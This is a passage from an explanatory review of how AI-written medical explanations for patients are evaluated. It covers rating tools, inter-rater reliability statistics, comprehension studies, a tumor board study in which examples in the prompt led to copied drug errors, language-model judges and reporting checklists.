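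Marking errors gives more detail but takes much longer. For *VeriFact* (2025), 25 clinicians checked 13,290 statements against patients' records, with three clinicians per statement. This took 1,618 hours, or nearly two and a half minutes per judgement. Annotators can also grade how serious each error is. At a hospital McKinney and colleagues describe, physicians reviewing generated discharge summaries recorded the type of each error and the severity and likelihood of the harm it could cause.

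### DISCERN and PEMAT

Researchers often use an existing questionnaire instead of writing their own. *DISCERN* (1999) introduced one for judging written information about treatment choices. An expert panel drew up the criteria from material on heart attacks, endometriosis and chronic fatigue syndrome.

DISCERN has 15 questions and an overall rating. According to the University of Oxford's *Quick reference guide to the DISCERN criteria*, a good publication gives its sources and date, is balanced, and describes any uncertainty, the benefits and risks of treatment, and what would happen without treatment. The criteria don't cover whether the statements are true, so a text could score well and still give the wrong dose. A short explanation of one scan result would score badly because it doesn't set out a choice of treatments. The University of Oxford allows raters to skip a question that doesn't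 apply, but tells them not to use selected questions on their own.

The Patient Education Materials Assessment Tool (PEMAT) suits explanations better. Shoemaker, Wolf and Brach prepared the tool for the US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ). In *An Instrument To Assess the Understandability and Actionability of Print and Audiovisual Patient Education Materials*, they present it as a guide to whether patients will be able to understand and act on information. AHRQ's *What Is the PEMAT?* reports four rounds of reliability testing with raters untrained in the tool, and testing with consumers.

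PEMAT rates whether a text is understandable and actionable, but not whether it is accurate or safe. Text B, the lung-clot explanation that leaves out "do not", tells the patient plainly what to do, so it could score well on both qualities. A study that uses PEMAT or DISCERN therefore also needs clinicians to check the medical content.

### How far raters agree

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is a common measure of inter-rater reliability for numerical scales. It gives the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the texts. One common version, for the average of $k$ raters, is

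$$\text{ICC} = \frac{V_T}{V_T + (V_R + V_E)/k}$$

where $V_T$ is the variance between texts, $V_R$ the variance due to some raters being stricter, and $V_E$ the remaining variance, including disagreements about particular texts. More raters give a higher value, because their individual errors partly cancel out.

In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, the ICC was 0.49 for the average of the five physicians' ratings and 0.50 for the average of the ten lay people's ratings. Solving the formula for a single rater gives about 0.16 for a physician and 0.09 for a lay person. With two such physicians, a common number in published studies, the ICC would be only 0.28, and reaching 0.80 would take about 21 physicians.

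Raters who disagree about individual texts can still rank whole systems consistently. *Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) asked four experienced specialists to choose between two methods' explanations of a model's output for 50 patient episodes. On a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance, their agreement was 0.04 for the quality of the reasoning, 0.18 for actionability and −0.06 for faithfulness. Yet their majority votes favoured the same method as a language-model judge did on all three qualities.

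The two results are compatible. When two specialists both picked a winner for reasoning, they agreed 68 per cent of the time, which is what we would expect if every specialist preferred the same method in 80 per cent of episodes and their exceptions overlapped only by chance. Expert ratings can therefore have the same limitation as BLEU, which tracked quality better when averaged over many texts than in single texts.

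### When errors are rare

For yes-or-no judgements, such as whether a text contains a critical error, researchers often correct the rate of agreement for chance:

$$\frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

$p_o$ is the share of texts on which two raters agree, and $p_e$ is the share on which they would agree by chance. Cohen's kappa estimates $p_e$ from how often each rater flags a text. Gwet's AC1 uses $p_e = 2q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the share of texts a rater flags, averaged over the two raters.

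Suppose two clinicians check 200 explanations. Both flag the same two, each flags four that the other passes, and both pass the remaining 190. They agree on 96 per cent of the texts. Because they flag so few, the chance agreement used to calculate kappa is 94 per cent, and kappa is only 0.31. The chance agreement used for AC1 is 6 per cent, and AC1 is 0.96.

Both kappa and AC1 can mislead. The clinicians nearly always reach the same verdict, but kappa makes them look unreliable. AC1 suggests almost perfect agreement, even though only two of the ten texts flagged by either clinician were flagged by both. Those ten texts matter most for safety, so a study should report the counts along with any coefficient.

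When errors are even rarer, an agreement coefficient may be undefined. *MedCaseAgent* (2026), which describes a system that writes reports on rare diseases, compared clinicians' ratings with those of a language-model judge in 30 paired assessments. All the ratings for hallucination (invented content) fell in one category, so both kappa and the ICC were undefined. In the study by Afolabi and colleagues, physicians made 450 judgements about whether answers contained invented facts and flagged an answer only once. The other four physicians who read that answer did not flag it.

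Neither study can show how well its raters detect invented content. A team could measure this by adding some texts with planted errors, such as a reversed instruction or a wrong dose, and counting how many of the errors each clinician catches.

### What unreliable ratings do to a correlation

Random errors in the ratings lower their correlation with any metric. If the errors are unrelated to the metric, the size of the effect, called attenuation, is

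$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}} \times \sqrt{\text{reliability of metric} \times \text{reliability of ratings}}$$

In the lumbar fusion study, the surgeons' average clarity rating had a reliability of 0.445. If a perfectly repeatable metric had a true correlation of 0.5 with clarity, its observed correlation with the ratings would be 0.5 × √0.445, or about 0.33. Even a perfect metric of clarity would have an observed correlation of only about 0.67.

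The formula can also be used in reverse, to correct an observed correlation for unreliable ratings. This raises FKGL's correlation with the surgeons' clarity ratings from 0.15 to 0.22, which still means that harder texts were rated slightly clearer. The approximate confidence interval widens to between −0.09 and 0.52. Correcting for unreliable ratings therefore doesn't support the idea that these surgeons found answers with lower grade levels clearer, but the size of the relationship remains very uncertain.

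If BLEU and ROUGE are meant to measure how close an explanation is to what a good clinician would write, their reliability is below 1 too, and the correction should include it. They always give the same score for the same pair of texts, but a second clinician would have written a different reference, which would have changed the scores.

Correlations fall further when nearly all texts get top marks. Suppose the real differences between texts and the noise in the ratings each have a variance of 0.25. The reliability is then 0.50, and the highest correlation a perfectly repeatable metric could reach with the ratings is 0.71. If the texts are all good and the variance of their real differences falls to 0.05, the reliability drops to 0.17 and the limit to 0.41, even though the raters are as precise as before.

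The choice of question can help ratings reveal differences between texts. In *Comparing artificial intelligence- vs clinician-authored summaries of simulated primary care electronic health records*, clinicians agreed that a summary contained relevant information in 96.7 per cent of cases when a clinician had written it and 92.9 per cent when a model had, a small difference. When asked whether the summary was free of superfluous information, they agreed in 91.9 per cent of cases for clinicians' summaries but only 40.5 per cent for the model's.

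### Readers' ratings and readers' understanding

Making ratings more reliable would not help if raters consistently misjudge what readers understand. Guo, Sohn and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Are LLM-generated plain language summaries truly understandable?* with 150 online workers who had no medical training. They took 50 biomedical abstracts, each with a human-written plain-language summary, and had GPT-4 write six more summaries of each abstract. Four of the six prompts each stressed one quality (simplicity, informativeness, coherence or faithfulness), one stressed all four, and one stressed none.

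Each worker read a summary, answered three multiple-choice questions about the study's motivation, methods and results, and rated the summary from 1 to 5 on several qualities. The workers gave similar ratings to GPT-4's summaries and the human-written ones. The only significant difference was a lower rating for background information in the summaries that stressed informativeness. The summaries that GPT-4 wrote for simplicity got the lowest ratings for simplicity.

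The questions gave a different result. Readers of the human-written summaries answered significantly more of them correctly, though the differences in a free recall test were not significant. FKGL was misleading here, as it gave significantly lower grades, which indicate easier text, to all six kinds of GPT-4 summary. Readers of GPT-4's summaries may have answered fewer questions correctly because those summaries were longer. The questions could also have favoured readers of the human-written summaries if they were based on those summaries.

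Guo and colleagues then used 459 responses that passed checks on attention and time spent to test how well ratings and ten automatic metrics predicted each reader's score on the questions. Each coefficient in the table is the change in normalised accuracy when a rating or metric rises by one standard deviation. If accuracy runs from 0 to 1, a coefficient of 0.04 means a change of four percentage points.

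| Predictor | Coefficient | Adjusted p |
|---|---|---|
| Readers' rating of faithfulness | 0.048 | 0.014 |
| Readers' rating of simplicity | 0.037 | 0.029 |
| QAEval | 0.039 | 0.035 |
| Better of two coherence metrics | 0.033 | 0.053 |
| BERTScore | 0.011 | 0.655 |
| BLEU | 0.007 | 0.717 |
| ROUGE (average of three versions) | −0.001 | 0.961 |

QAEval was the only metric with a significant result. It generates questions from the reference and checks whether a model can answer them from the candidate, so it resembles the readers' test. The two coherence metrics narrowly missed significance, and the confidence intervals for QAEval (0.013 to 0.065) and BLEU (−0.019 to 0.034) overlap, so the study doesn't prove that QAEval is better.

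The readers' ratings did predict understanding slightly. But readers rated simplicity after answering the questions, so those who struggled with the questions may have rated the summary lower as a result. The ratings might have predicted understanding less well if readers had given them before the questions.

A newer trial found no difference in understanding. In *Comparison of AI-assisted and human-generated plain language summaries for Cochrane reviews*, Devane, Pope and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 465 adults to read three published summaries or three that ChatGPT had helped to write, and analysed results from 453. Average scores on ten questions were 89.0 per cent for the human-written summaries and 88.9 per cent for the AI-assisted ones, with a 95 per cent interval for the difference of −1.9 to 2.0 percentage points.

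Before the trial, people had checked the AI-assisted summaries and corrected errors in the numbers. The participants also rated their own English reading at 7 out of 10 or better. Scores near 90 per cent leave little room for one group to do better. The trial shows that a model's draft checked by people can work as well as a human-written summary for good readers. It used only three reviews and didn't test unchecked explanations or people who read poorly.

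### Clinicians and patients rating the same texts

Clinicians can't read a text as if they lacked their training, though they may know from experience which words confuse patients. Han, Barnes and colleagues (2026) compared clinicians' ratings with parents' in *Evaluating Large Language Model–Generated Clinical Summaries Through a Dual-Perspective Framework*. GPT-4o mini summarised the notes of 50 patients in a children's cardiac intensive care unit. Two cardiologists and two parents of other heart patients rated each summary on four-point scales.

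The parents rated the summaries' helpfulness between 3.25 and 3.36 on average, depending on the question. The cardiologists, who estimated how helpful a summary would be to a family, gave 2.97, a statistically significant difference. The parents also found the summaries easy to read, with an average rating of 3.36, although the summaries were written at a grade level of 10.6 and the prompt had asked for 6 to 8.

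The cardiologists may still be right, even though the parents gave higher ratings. They rated completeness only 3.04 on average, and they may have judged a summary less helpful because of omissions that a parent would not notice. Some parents came from an advocacy group, and none was reading about their own child, so other families might find the same text harder.

In another comparison, the experts gave higher ratings than the lay readers. In *ChatGPT‐4o Compared With Human Researchers in Writing Plain‐Language Summaries for Cochrane Reviews* (Ágústsdóttir, Rosenberg and Baker, 2025), two Cochrane editors and 11 lay people rated 36 summaries. The editors, who were also co-authors of the study, gave a median readability score of 10 out of 10, significantly higher than the lay people's 9. Since experts can err in either direction, researchers can't turn an expert's rating into a patient's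 by adding or subtracting a point.

Afolabi and colleagues' study shows how the two groups can rank models differently.

| Model | Accuracy (physicians) | Completeness (physicians) | Ease of understanding (lay) | Actionability (lay) | Trust (lay) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 4.03 | 4.19 | 3.83 | 4.36 | 3.98 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 3.65 | 3.24 | 4.03 | 3.87 | 3.91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.49 | 2.98 | 4.20 | 3.65 | 3.83 |

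Physicians' ratings for accuracy and completeness put the models in the reverse order of lay readers' ratings for ease of understanding, perhaps because the more complete answers gave readers more to take in. Afolabi and colleagues say the lay ratings differed little between the models, which is true for trust but not for actionability, where ChatGPT scored 0.71 points higher than Gemini.

Lay trust was a poor guide to accuracy within each model's answers. Its correlation with the physicians' accuracy ratings was 0.47 for Gemini but 0.12 for Claude and 0.03 for ChatGPT. With reliabilities of 0.49 and 0.50, attenuation would halve a true correlation, so the last two might really be about 0.23 and 0.06. (The same correction would raise Gemini's to 0.96, which shows how rough it is with only 30 answers per model.)

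Experts may also undervalue very simple text. In the study by Tran and colleagues, experts rated the clarity of GPT-4's text on one dataset at an average of 2.60 out of 5 when the prompt asked for second-grade language and 4.55 when it asked for eleventh-grade language. GPT-4 may have written badly at second grade, since Tran and colleagues' own model got 4.05 at that level. But their model also got a higher rating, 4.65, at eleventh grade. Only people who need second-grade text could show whether the experts' ratings reflect those readers' needs.

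### Which judge for which quality

A clinician with access to the patient's record needs to rate correctness and safety, because a patient usually can't tell a wrong dose from a right one. Both clinicians and patients need to rate completeness, because clinicians know which warnings are essential and patients know which of their questions the text didn't answer.

Patients are the right people to rate trust, tone and perceived helpfulness, because these are reactions to the text. In *Enhancing Patient Understanding of Perianal Fistula MRI Findings Using ChatGPT*, 61 patients rated generated summaries as much more readable than the original scan reports but trusted the two about equally. A clinician guessing at their reactions might well have expected trust to rise with readability. High trust is desirable only if clinicians have found the text correct, because trust in a wrong explanation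 makes harm more likely.

Measuring whether readers understand an explanation requires a comprehension test. In *Toward Human-Centered Readability Evaluation*, İlgen and Hattab (2025) define clarity as how accurately and confidently readers can extract the intended meaning, and list quizzes as one way to measure it. They cite an experiment by Leroy and colleagues in which simplifying health texts raised correct answers from 33 to 59 per cent, with the largest gains among people with less education or limited English. The test should therefore include such readers, and its questions should cover what the patient must know as well as the topic of the text.

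Judging whether a text is safe to act on takes both a patient and a clinician. Researchers could ask patients what they would do after reading an explanation, then have a clinician judge those actions without seeing the text. In the lung-clot example, a patient who read Text A would say they would keep taking the blood thinner until the clinic told them to stop. A patient who read Text B might say they could stop whenever they liked, and the clinician would recognise the danger at once.

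## What is gained by reporting automatic scores and expert ratings together

Reporting automatic scores and expert ratings together lets readers see whether both lead to the same decision. Researchers at Essen University Hospital in Germany collected both for the same system, and the version with the best automatic scores was not the one experts rated highest.

### The tumor board study

A molecular tumor board is a group of specialists who recommend treatment for advanced cancer based on genetic changes in the tumor. They record their findings and recommendations in a protocol that few patients could follow. In *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients*, Pakull (2026) tested whether language models could draft a version for the patient.

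As references, the team used patient versions of 47 protocols, written by an experienced oncologist who followed a guideline developed with communication specialists and a patient advisory board. It also had 269 protocols without a patient version. The team tested eight open-weight models, which a hospital can run on its own computers, with two prompts. Both prompts described the task and the style, and the second added an example of the oncologist's writing for each section the model had to fill in.

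The automatic scores included ROUGE-1, BERTScore and the Wiener Sachtextformel, a German readability formula that gives an approximate school grade. The grade rises by about 0.27 for each extra word per sentence and for each extra percentage point of words with three or more syllables. Adding the example significantly improved all three scores for all eight models.

Llama-3.3-70B had the best automatic results, so the team then had seven oncologists check its texts for 25 cases in both versions. Two oncologists rated each text independently, with the original protocol beside it. They did not know which prompt had produced the text, and none saw the same case twice.

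| Llama-3.3-70B | Without example | With example | Oncologist's own texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-1 (median) | 0.53 | 0.67 | – |
| BERTScore (median) | 0.53 | 0.63 | – |
| German readability grade (median) | 10.88 | 10.73 | 10.89 |
| Errors marked, both raters together | 108 | 145 | – |
| Texts with a critical error | 5 of 25 | 10 of 25 | – |
| Effort to correct, 1 (very low) to 5 (median) | 2.5 | 3.0 | – |
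| Would recommend to a colleague, 0 to 10 (median) | 7.0 | 6.5 | – |

A team that saw only the first three rows would have chosen the prompt with the example, but the oncologists' results all favour the prompt without it.

Pakull concludes that the example improved all automatic metrics, which is slightly too broad. The team also used a language model trained to rate the complexity of German text, which rated the texts written with the example as significantly more complex for four of the eight models, including Llama-3.3-70B.

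### How the example caused errors

The oncologists classified each error by type, scope and severity. The types were factual error, omission, noise (unnecessary or misleading content) and language error. The scope was internal if the error concerned the patient's own protocol and external if it concerned general medical knowledge. The severity was minor, major or critical. Major errors could mislead the patient but were unlikely to cause direct harm, and a single critical error made the text unacceptable for clinical use.

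The distinction between internal and external matters because a good explanation for patients includes background that isn't in the source. Many error schemes count every addition as an invention, so they penalise even a correct definition of a gene. In the Essen scheme, an external statement is a factual error only if it contradicts established medical knowledge.

Without the example, language errors were the most common type, at 37 per cent. With it, factual errors were the most common, at 48 per cent. Much of the increase in critical errors came from content the model carried over from the example, which was about a different patient. The oncologists marked 18 such errors in six texts. Some texts recommended the example's drug to a patient for whom it wasn't indicated, some gave the wrong approval status for a treatment, and some cited the example's clinical trials instead of the relevant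 ones.

In one case, the tumor board had recommended considering the patient for a trial aimed at their mutation. The model left out the trial and recommended olaparib, a cancer drug that appeared in the example but not in the patient's protocol.

The same copying can raise an overlap score. One oncologist wrote both the references and the examples, so a model that picks up this writer's phrases will match more of the reference, whether or not its facts are correct. Giving the wrong drug name, or writing "right" instead of "left", barely lowers the score.

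Poor judgement about what mattered accounted for more of the critical errors than carry-over did, with 24 marks in 12 texts. Some texts explained a genetic change with no bearing on treatment, for example, or left out genetic counselling. These errors occurred with both prompts, but more often with the one that included the example.

### How strong the evidence is

None of the differences between the two versions in the oncologists' ratings was statistically significant. The difference in the number of texts with a critical error could not have been. Even in the strongest possible result, where the five cases with a critical error in the first version also had one in the second, along with five new cases, a two-sided sign test gives a p-value of 0.06. If the true rates are 20 and 40 per cent and errors in the two versions are independent, a study would need about 85 cases for an 80 per cent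 chance of detecting the difference.

Pakull argues that the consistent direction of the results points to a real effect, but this support is weakened because the results aren't independent. The same oncologists rated the same texts, and they expected more work on texts with more errors (the correlation was 0.55). The olaparib case is better evidence and needs no significance test, because the drug was in the example but not in the patient's protocol.

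The agreement figures also need care, because Gwet's AC1 is high whenever raters seldom flag anything. Pakull reports an AC1 of 0.72 for all errors and 0.94 for critical errors, and takes the second figure as support for the critical error rate. The two groups of critical errors described above total 42 marks in 1,420 paragraph ratings, or about 3 per cent. If the team calculated AC1 by paragraph, two raters who each flagged 3 per cent of paragraphs at random would also get about 0.94. A count of the critical errors that both oncologists marked would be more informative.

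The published count of 10 texts with critical errors probably depends on how the team combined the two ratings. With the example, the median number of critical errors per text, averaged over the two raters, was 0.5, so at least 13 of the 25 texts had a critical error marked by at least one oncologist. The count of 10 therefore seems to include only texts that averaged at least one critical error per rater.

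The oncologists checked only one model, which the team had chosen using the metrics that the study calls into question, and these did not include ROUGE-L or FKGL. ROUGE-L would probably have risen too, since copied phrases keep their word order, but the study didn't test this. The study shows that overlap and safety can move in opposite directions, but not how often they do.

### A division of work

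FKGL can flag text that may be too hard. The Essen results show why it shouldn't be used for more than that, at least if the German formula is a fair guide. The oncologist's texts had a median grade of 10.89, and both of the model's versions were within 0.2 of that, too close to tell from the grade which was better.

Overlap scores can show that a system's output has changed. A rise in ROUGE-1 from 0.53 to 0.67 after a change of prompt reflects a large shift in wording, which is a reason to read the new texts but doesn't show that they are better. A team that puts an example in its prompt could also compute the overlap between each output and the example. High overlap in a section that should be specific to the patient, such as the treatment recommendation, would suggest that the system carried text over from the example. The Essen study did not test this check, but it takes almost no extra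 work.

Experts have to judge correctness and harm. Their ratings may be better in a study than in hospital practice, because study raters are asked to look for errors. Pakull notes that clinicians tend to trust generated drafts too much and check them less well under the pressure of routine work.

The automatic scores covered eight models and hundreds of protocols, far more than seven oncologists could have checked, while the oncologists found the errors that the scores missed. Readers who see both can also tell that Llama-3.3-70B was chosen using ROUGE-1 and similar scores, and that another of the eight models might have made fewer critical errors.

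### Whether experts cost too much

Clinicians can't read every explanation, which is the usual objection to expert ratings, but they only need to read some of them. How many they need to read depends on the question.

Experts need to rate far fewer texts to reject a system than to approve one. Five critical errors in 25 texts give a 95 per cent interval of roughly 9 to 39 per cent for the true error rate, so even the better Essen version was clearly unfit to send to patients unchecked. If clinicians find no critical error in $n$ randomly chosen texts, the true rate is probably below about $3/n$ (with 95 per cent confidence). Ruling out rates above 5 per cent therefore takes 60 texts without a critical error, and ruling out rates above 1 per cent takes 300. At ten minutes per text, rating 60 texts takes ten hours, which is feasible for most projects.

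Having a second rater for every text doubles the work, but rating only a subset twice still gives an estimate of reliability. The Essen oncologists produced 100 ratings of 50 texts. If only one text in five had had a second rater, the same number of ratings would have covered about 83 texts. The extra cases could have come from the 269 protocols without a patient version, because the oncologists compared the texts with the original protocols and needed no reference. However, a single reader misses errors that a second would catch, so texts with a suspected critical error should still go to a second clinician.

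Automatic scores can also make a limited number of ratings go further. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe a method for comparing two systems when people have rated only some of the cases. Let $\bar H$ be the average difference between the systems in human ratings, and $\bar M$ the average difference in a metric's scores. The estimate is

$$\hat\delta = \bar H_{\text{rated}} + \lambda\left(\bar M_{\text{unrated}} - \bar M_{\text{rated}}\right)$$

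The term in brackets corrects for chance differences between the rated and unrated cases, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. For any fixed $\lambda$ the estimate is unbiased even if the metric is poor, provided that the rated cases are a random sample. A better metric reduces the uncertainty more. With the best $\lambda$, the variance falls by the share

$$\rho^2 \times \frac{\text{unrated cases}}{\text{all cases}}$$

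where $\rho$ is the correlation between the human and metric differences across cases.

Because the correlation is squared, a weakly correlated metric reduces the variance very little. Suppose clinicians rate 50 of 200 cases and the correlation is 0.4. The variance falls by 12 per cent, about as much as it would if they rated seven more cases. With a correlation of 0.7, the reduction would be equivalent to rating about 29 more. Gao and colleagues tested the method on machine translation, where BLEU helped less than a metric trained on human ratings. *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation* (Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang, 2018), an earlier study of the same idea, found savings of only 7 to 13 per cent with the metrics of the time. It also found that better rating methods would help, since having people edit summaries instead of rating them on a scale cut the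 variation between annotators to a third.

The method estimates an average difference in ratings. It would do little for rare critical errors, which BLEU and ROUGE hardly register.

Automatic scores can also help choose which cases to rate. In Zouhar, Cui and Sachan (2025), *How to Select Datapoints for Efficient Human Evaluation of NLG Models?*, the best selection methods needed 70 to 80 per cent as many cases as random selection to rank systems equally well. One method picked cases on which a metric's scores varied most between systems, and another picked cases on which the systems' outputs differed most. The choice of metric mattered here too, as selection based on BLEU was no better than random.

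A team comparing two prompts could use the second method, starting with the cases where the outputs differ most. It could also pick cases where the metrics disagree, such as when a new version has an easier grade level but much lower overlap. Neither approach should replace the random sample. Text B, the lung-clot explanation without "do not", got the better score on FKGL, BLEU-4 and ROUGE-L, so a search for disagreement would miss it. Selected cases also can't give a fair error rate, because they aren't typical. Sixty random texts could provide the rate, and 20 selected ones could help find other kinds of error.

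### Language-model judges as a partial substitute

A language-model judge is cheaper than a clinician and, unlike BLEU, can compare an explanation with its source. The Essen group tried one in an earlier study, *Preliminary Evaluation of an Open-Source LLM for Lay Translation* (Pakull, Dada and colleagues, 2025). Llama-3.3-70B wrote patient versions of four tumor board protocols, then scored its own texts and a clinician's for correctness from 0 to 1. Its own texts averaged 0.84 without examples in the prompt and 0.81 with them, while the clinician's averaged 0.59.

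The clinician probably hadn't made more factual errors than the model. The judge had to determine whether a text was factually correct based on the input, and the clinician had deliberately left out technical detail and added background. Pakull and colleagues concluded that the judge couldn't fully separate such changes from real inaccuracies. Four protocols are too few to generalise from, and the judge may have favoured its own writing. The finding still led the group to use oncologists in the later study.

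A larger test gave similar results for missing information. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave three models several sets of instructions for judging whether answers to patients' questions were complete. They compared the verdicts with clinicians' annotations of 540 answers in one collection and with clinician-written criteria for 1,281 in another. They measured how often a judge scored a random incomplete answer below a random complete one, where guessing gives 0.5. The judges reached 0.49 to 0.66, excluding one set-up whose results were inflated by how the team built the comparison.

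Such a judge saves clinicians almost no work. To find 90 per cent of the incomplete answers, they would still have to read at least 90 per cent of all answers, about as many as with random selection. The judge and the clinician could also reach the same verdict for different reasons. When both marked an answer incomplete, their accounts of what was missing fully matched only 24.6 per cent of the time. For one answer about lifting weights in pregnancy, the clinician noted the lack of a warning about weights that could fall on the abdomen. The judge instead listed as missing the signs that the patient should stop exercising and the conditions, such as pre-eclampsia, that make lifting unsafe.

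These figures may understate what model judges can do today, since the strongest one tested was GPT-5 Mini, a small model from 2025. GPT-5 Mini also classified whether the judges' reasons matched the clinicians', so the 24.6 per cent figure depends partly on its classifications.

Judges do much better on narrow questions. *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026) used GPT-5.1 for tasks such as extracting the diagnoses from an answer and finding a diagnosis's position in a list. When a clinician checked the results, precision was at least 0.95 and recall at least 0.96 on every task. This contrast fits the findings of *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), a review of 134 studies in which judges often agreed moderately or strongly with experts, but their reliability varied a lot between tasks.

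A judge is therefore most useful when someone has already narrowed the clinical question. "Which drugs does this explanation recommend, and does the protocol mention each of them?" is a better question for it than "Is this explanation safe?" A correct answer to the narrower question would have exposed the olaparib error, as would a simple search for drug names. A clinician would still have to decide whether a missing warning matters.

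McKinney and colleagues recommend using the same judge model throughout a study and choosing one from a different family than the models it evaluates. They also advise having people review a sample of the judgements and comparing the judge's agreement with people against the agreement between two people. If two clinicians agree on 80 per cent of texts, a judge that agrees with each of them on 78 per cent nearly matches that baseline. Judges can also favour longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Researchers can reduce these biases by controlling length and randomising the order.

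Using an automatic judge without human ratings can create false confidence. In Gao and colleagues' translation experiments, 95 per cent intervals based only on a GPT-4 judge's scores were very narrow, but they contained the true difference between systems only about 30 per cent of the time. When the same judge supplemented human ratings, the intervals contained the true difference close to 95 per cent of the time and were narrower than those from human ratings alone.

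### What a study should report

Six items would let a reader judge how far to trust a study's scores and ratings. The table compares these items with the 2026 primer by McKinney and colleagues and with TRIPOD-LLM, a checklist for medical studies of language models (Gallifant, Afshar and colleagues, 2025, *The TRIPOD-LLM reporting guideline for studies using large language models*).

| What to report | McKinney and colleagues | TRIPOD-LLM |
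|---|---|---|
| Software, version and settings for each metric | No specific advice for text metrics | Asks for a clear definition of the metrics |
| Scores of a second clinician's explanations against the references | Treat variation between clinicians as an important comparison, but not for overlap scores | Asks how the study compared the model with humans |
| The spread of scores as well as the average | Recommend confidence intervals | No specific item |
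| Number of errors by severity, and of texts with a critical error | Describe a hospital form that records severity and likelihood of harm | Asks for the presence and type of errors, not severity |
| Agreement between raters, with counts | Recommend measuring agreement | Asks for agreement and the share of texts rated more than once |
| Correlation between each metric and the ratings, with its interval | Recommend checking judges against people | Asks for the correlation where applicable, not its interval |

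The two guides cover expert ratings better than the metrics. Neither mentions choices such as stemming for ROUGE-L, smoothing for BLEU-4 or how lists are handled for FKGL, although each can change a score by more than the difference between two models' scores. McKinney and colleagues do advise reporting readability scores with a measure of accuracy, which would stop a study from presenting a low grade level as its main result.

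Averages can hide severe failures. The Essen team measured how closely the length of each generated section matched that of its reference, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The median was 0.8, which looks good, but the lowest score was −667, from a section more than 600 times as long as its reference. Reporting quartiles and extremes reveals such cases. For FKGL, a study could also give the number of texts above its grade limit.

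A study should state its rule for counting critical errors. The same ratings can give quite different totals depending on whether the rule is "either rater marked one", "both raters marked one" or "the average was at least one". The study should also give the counts behind any agreement coefficient.

The correlation belongs in the report even when the study compares only two versions. The Essen comparison shows that average ROUGE-1 and the number of critical errors rose together, but not whether the texts with the highest overlap within each version were also the most dangerous. A correlation across the texts within each version would show this. It should be reported with a confidence interval because samples are small. With 50 independent texts, a correlation of 0.30 has a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.53, so the metric could be nearly useless or fairly good.

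*Clinical applications and limitations of large language models in nephrology*, a review of 23 studies, applied the TRIPOD-LLM checklist and found that many of the studies left out details of their data, models and prompts, and that few shared their code. Gallifant and colleagues stress that the checklist covers reporting and does not measure a study's quality. A study could therefore report its expert ratings in full even if those ratings were unreliable.

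Publishing a table with one row per text would cover several of the six items. Each row would hold the automatic scores, each rater's error counts by severity, and the system version. Other researchers could then compute the spread, agreement and correlations themselves. Privacy rules may prevent a hospital from releasing the texts, as they did in Essen, but a table of scores and counts contains far less information about any patient.
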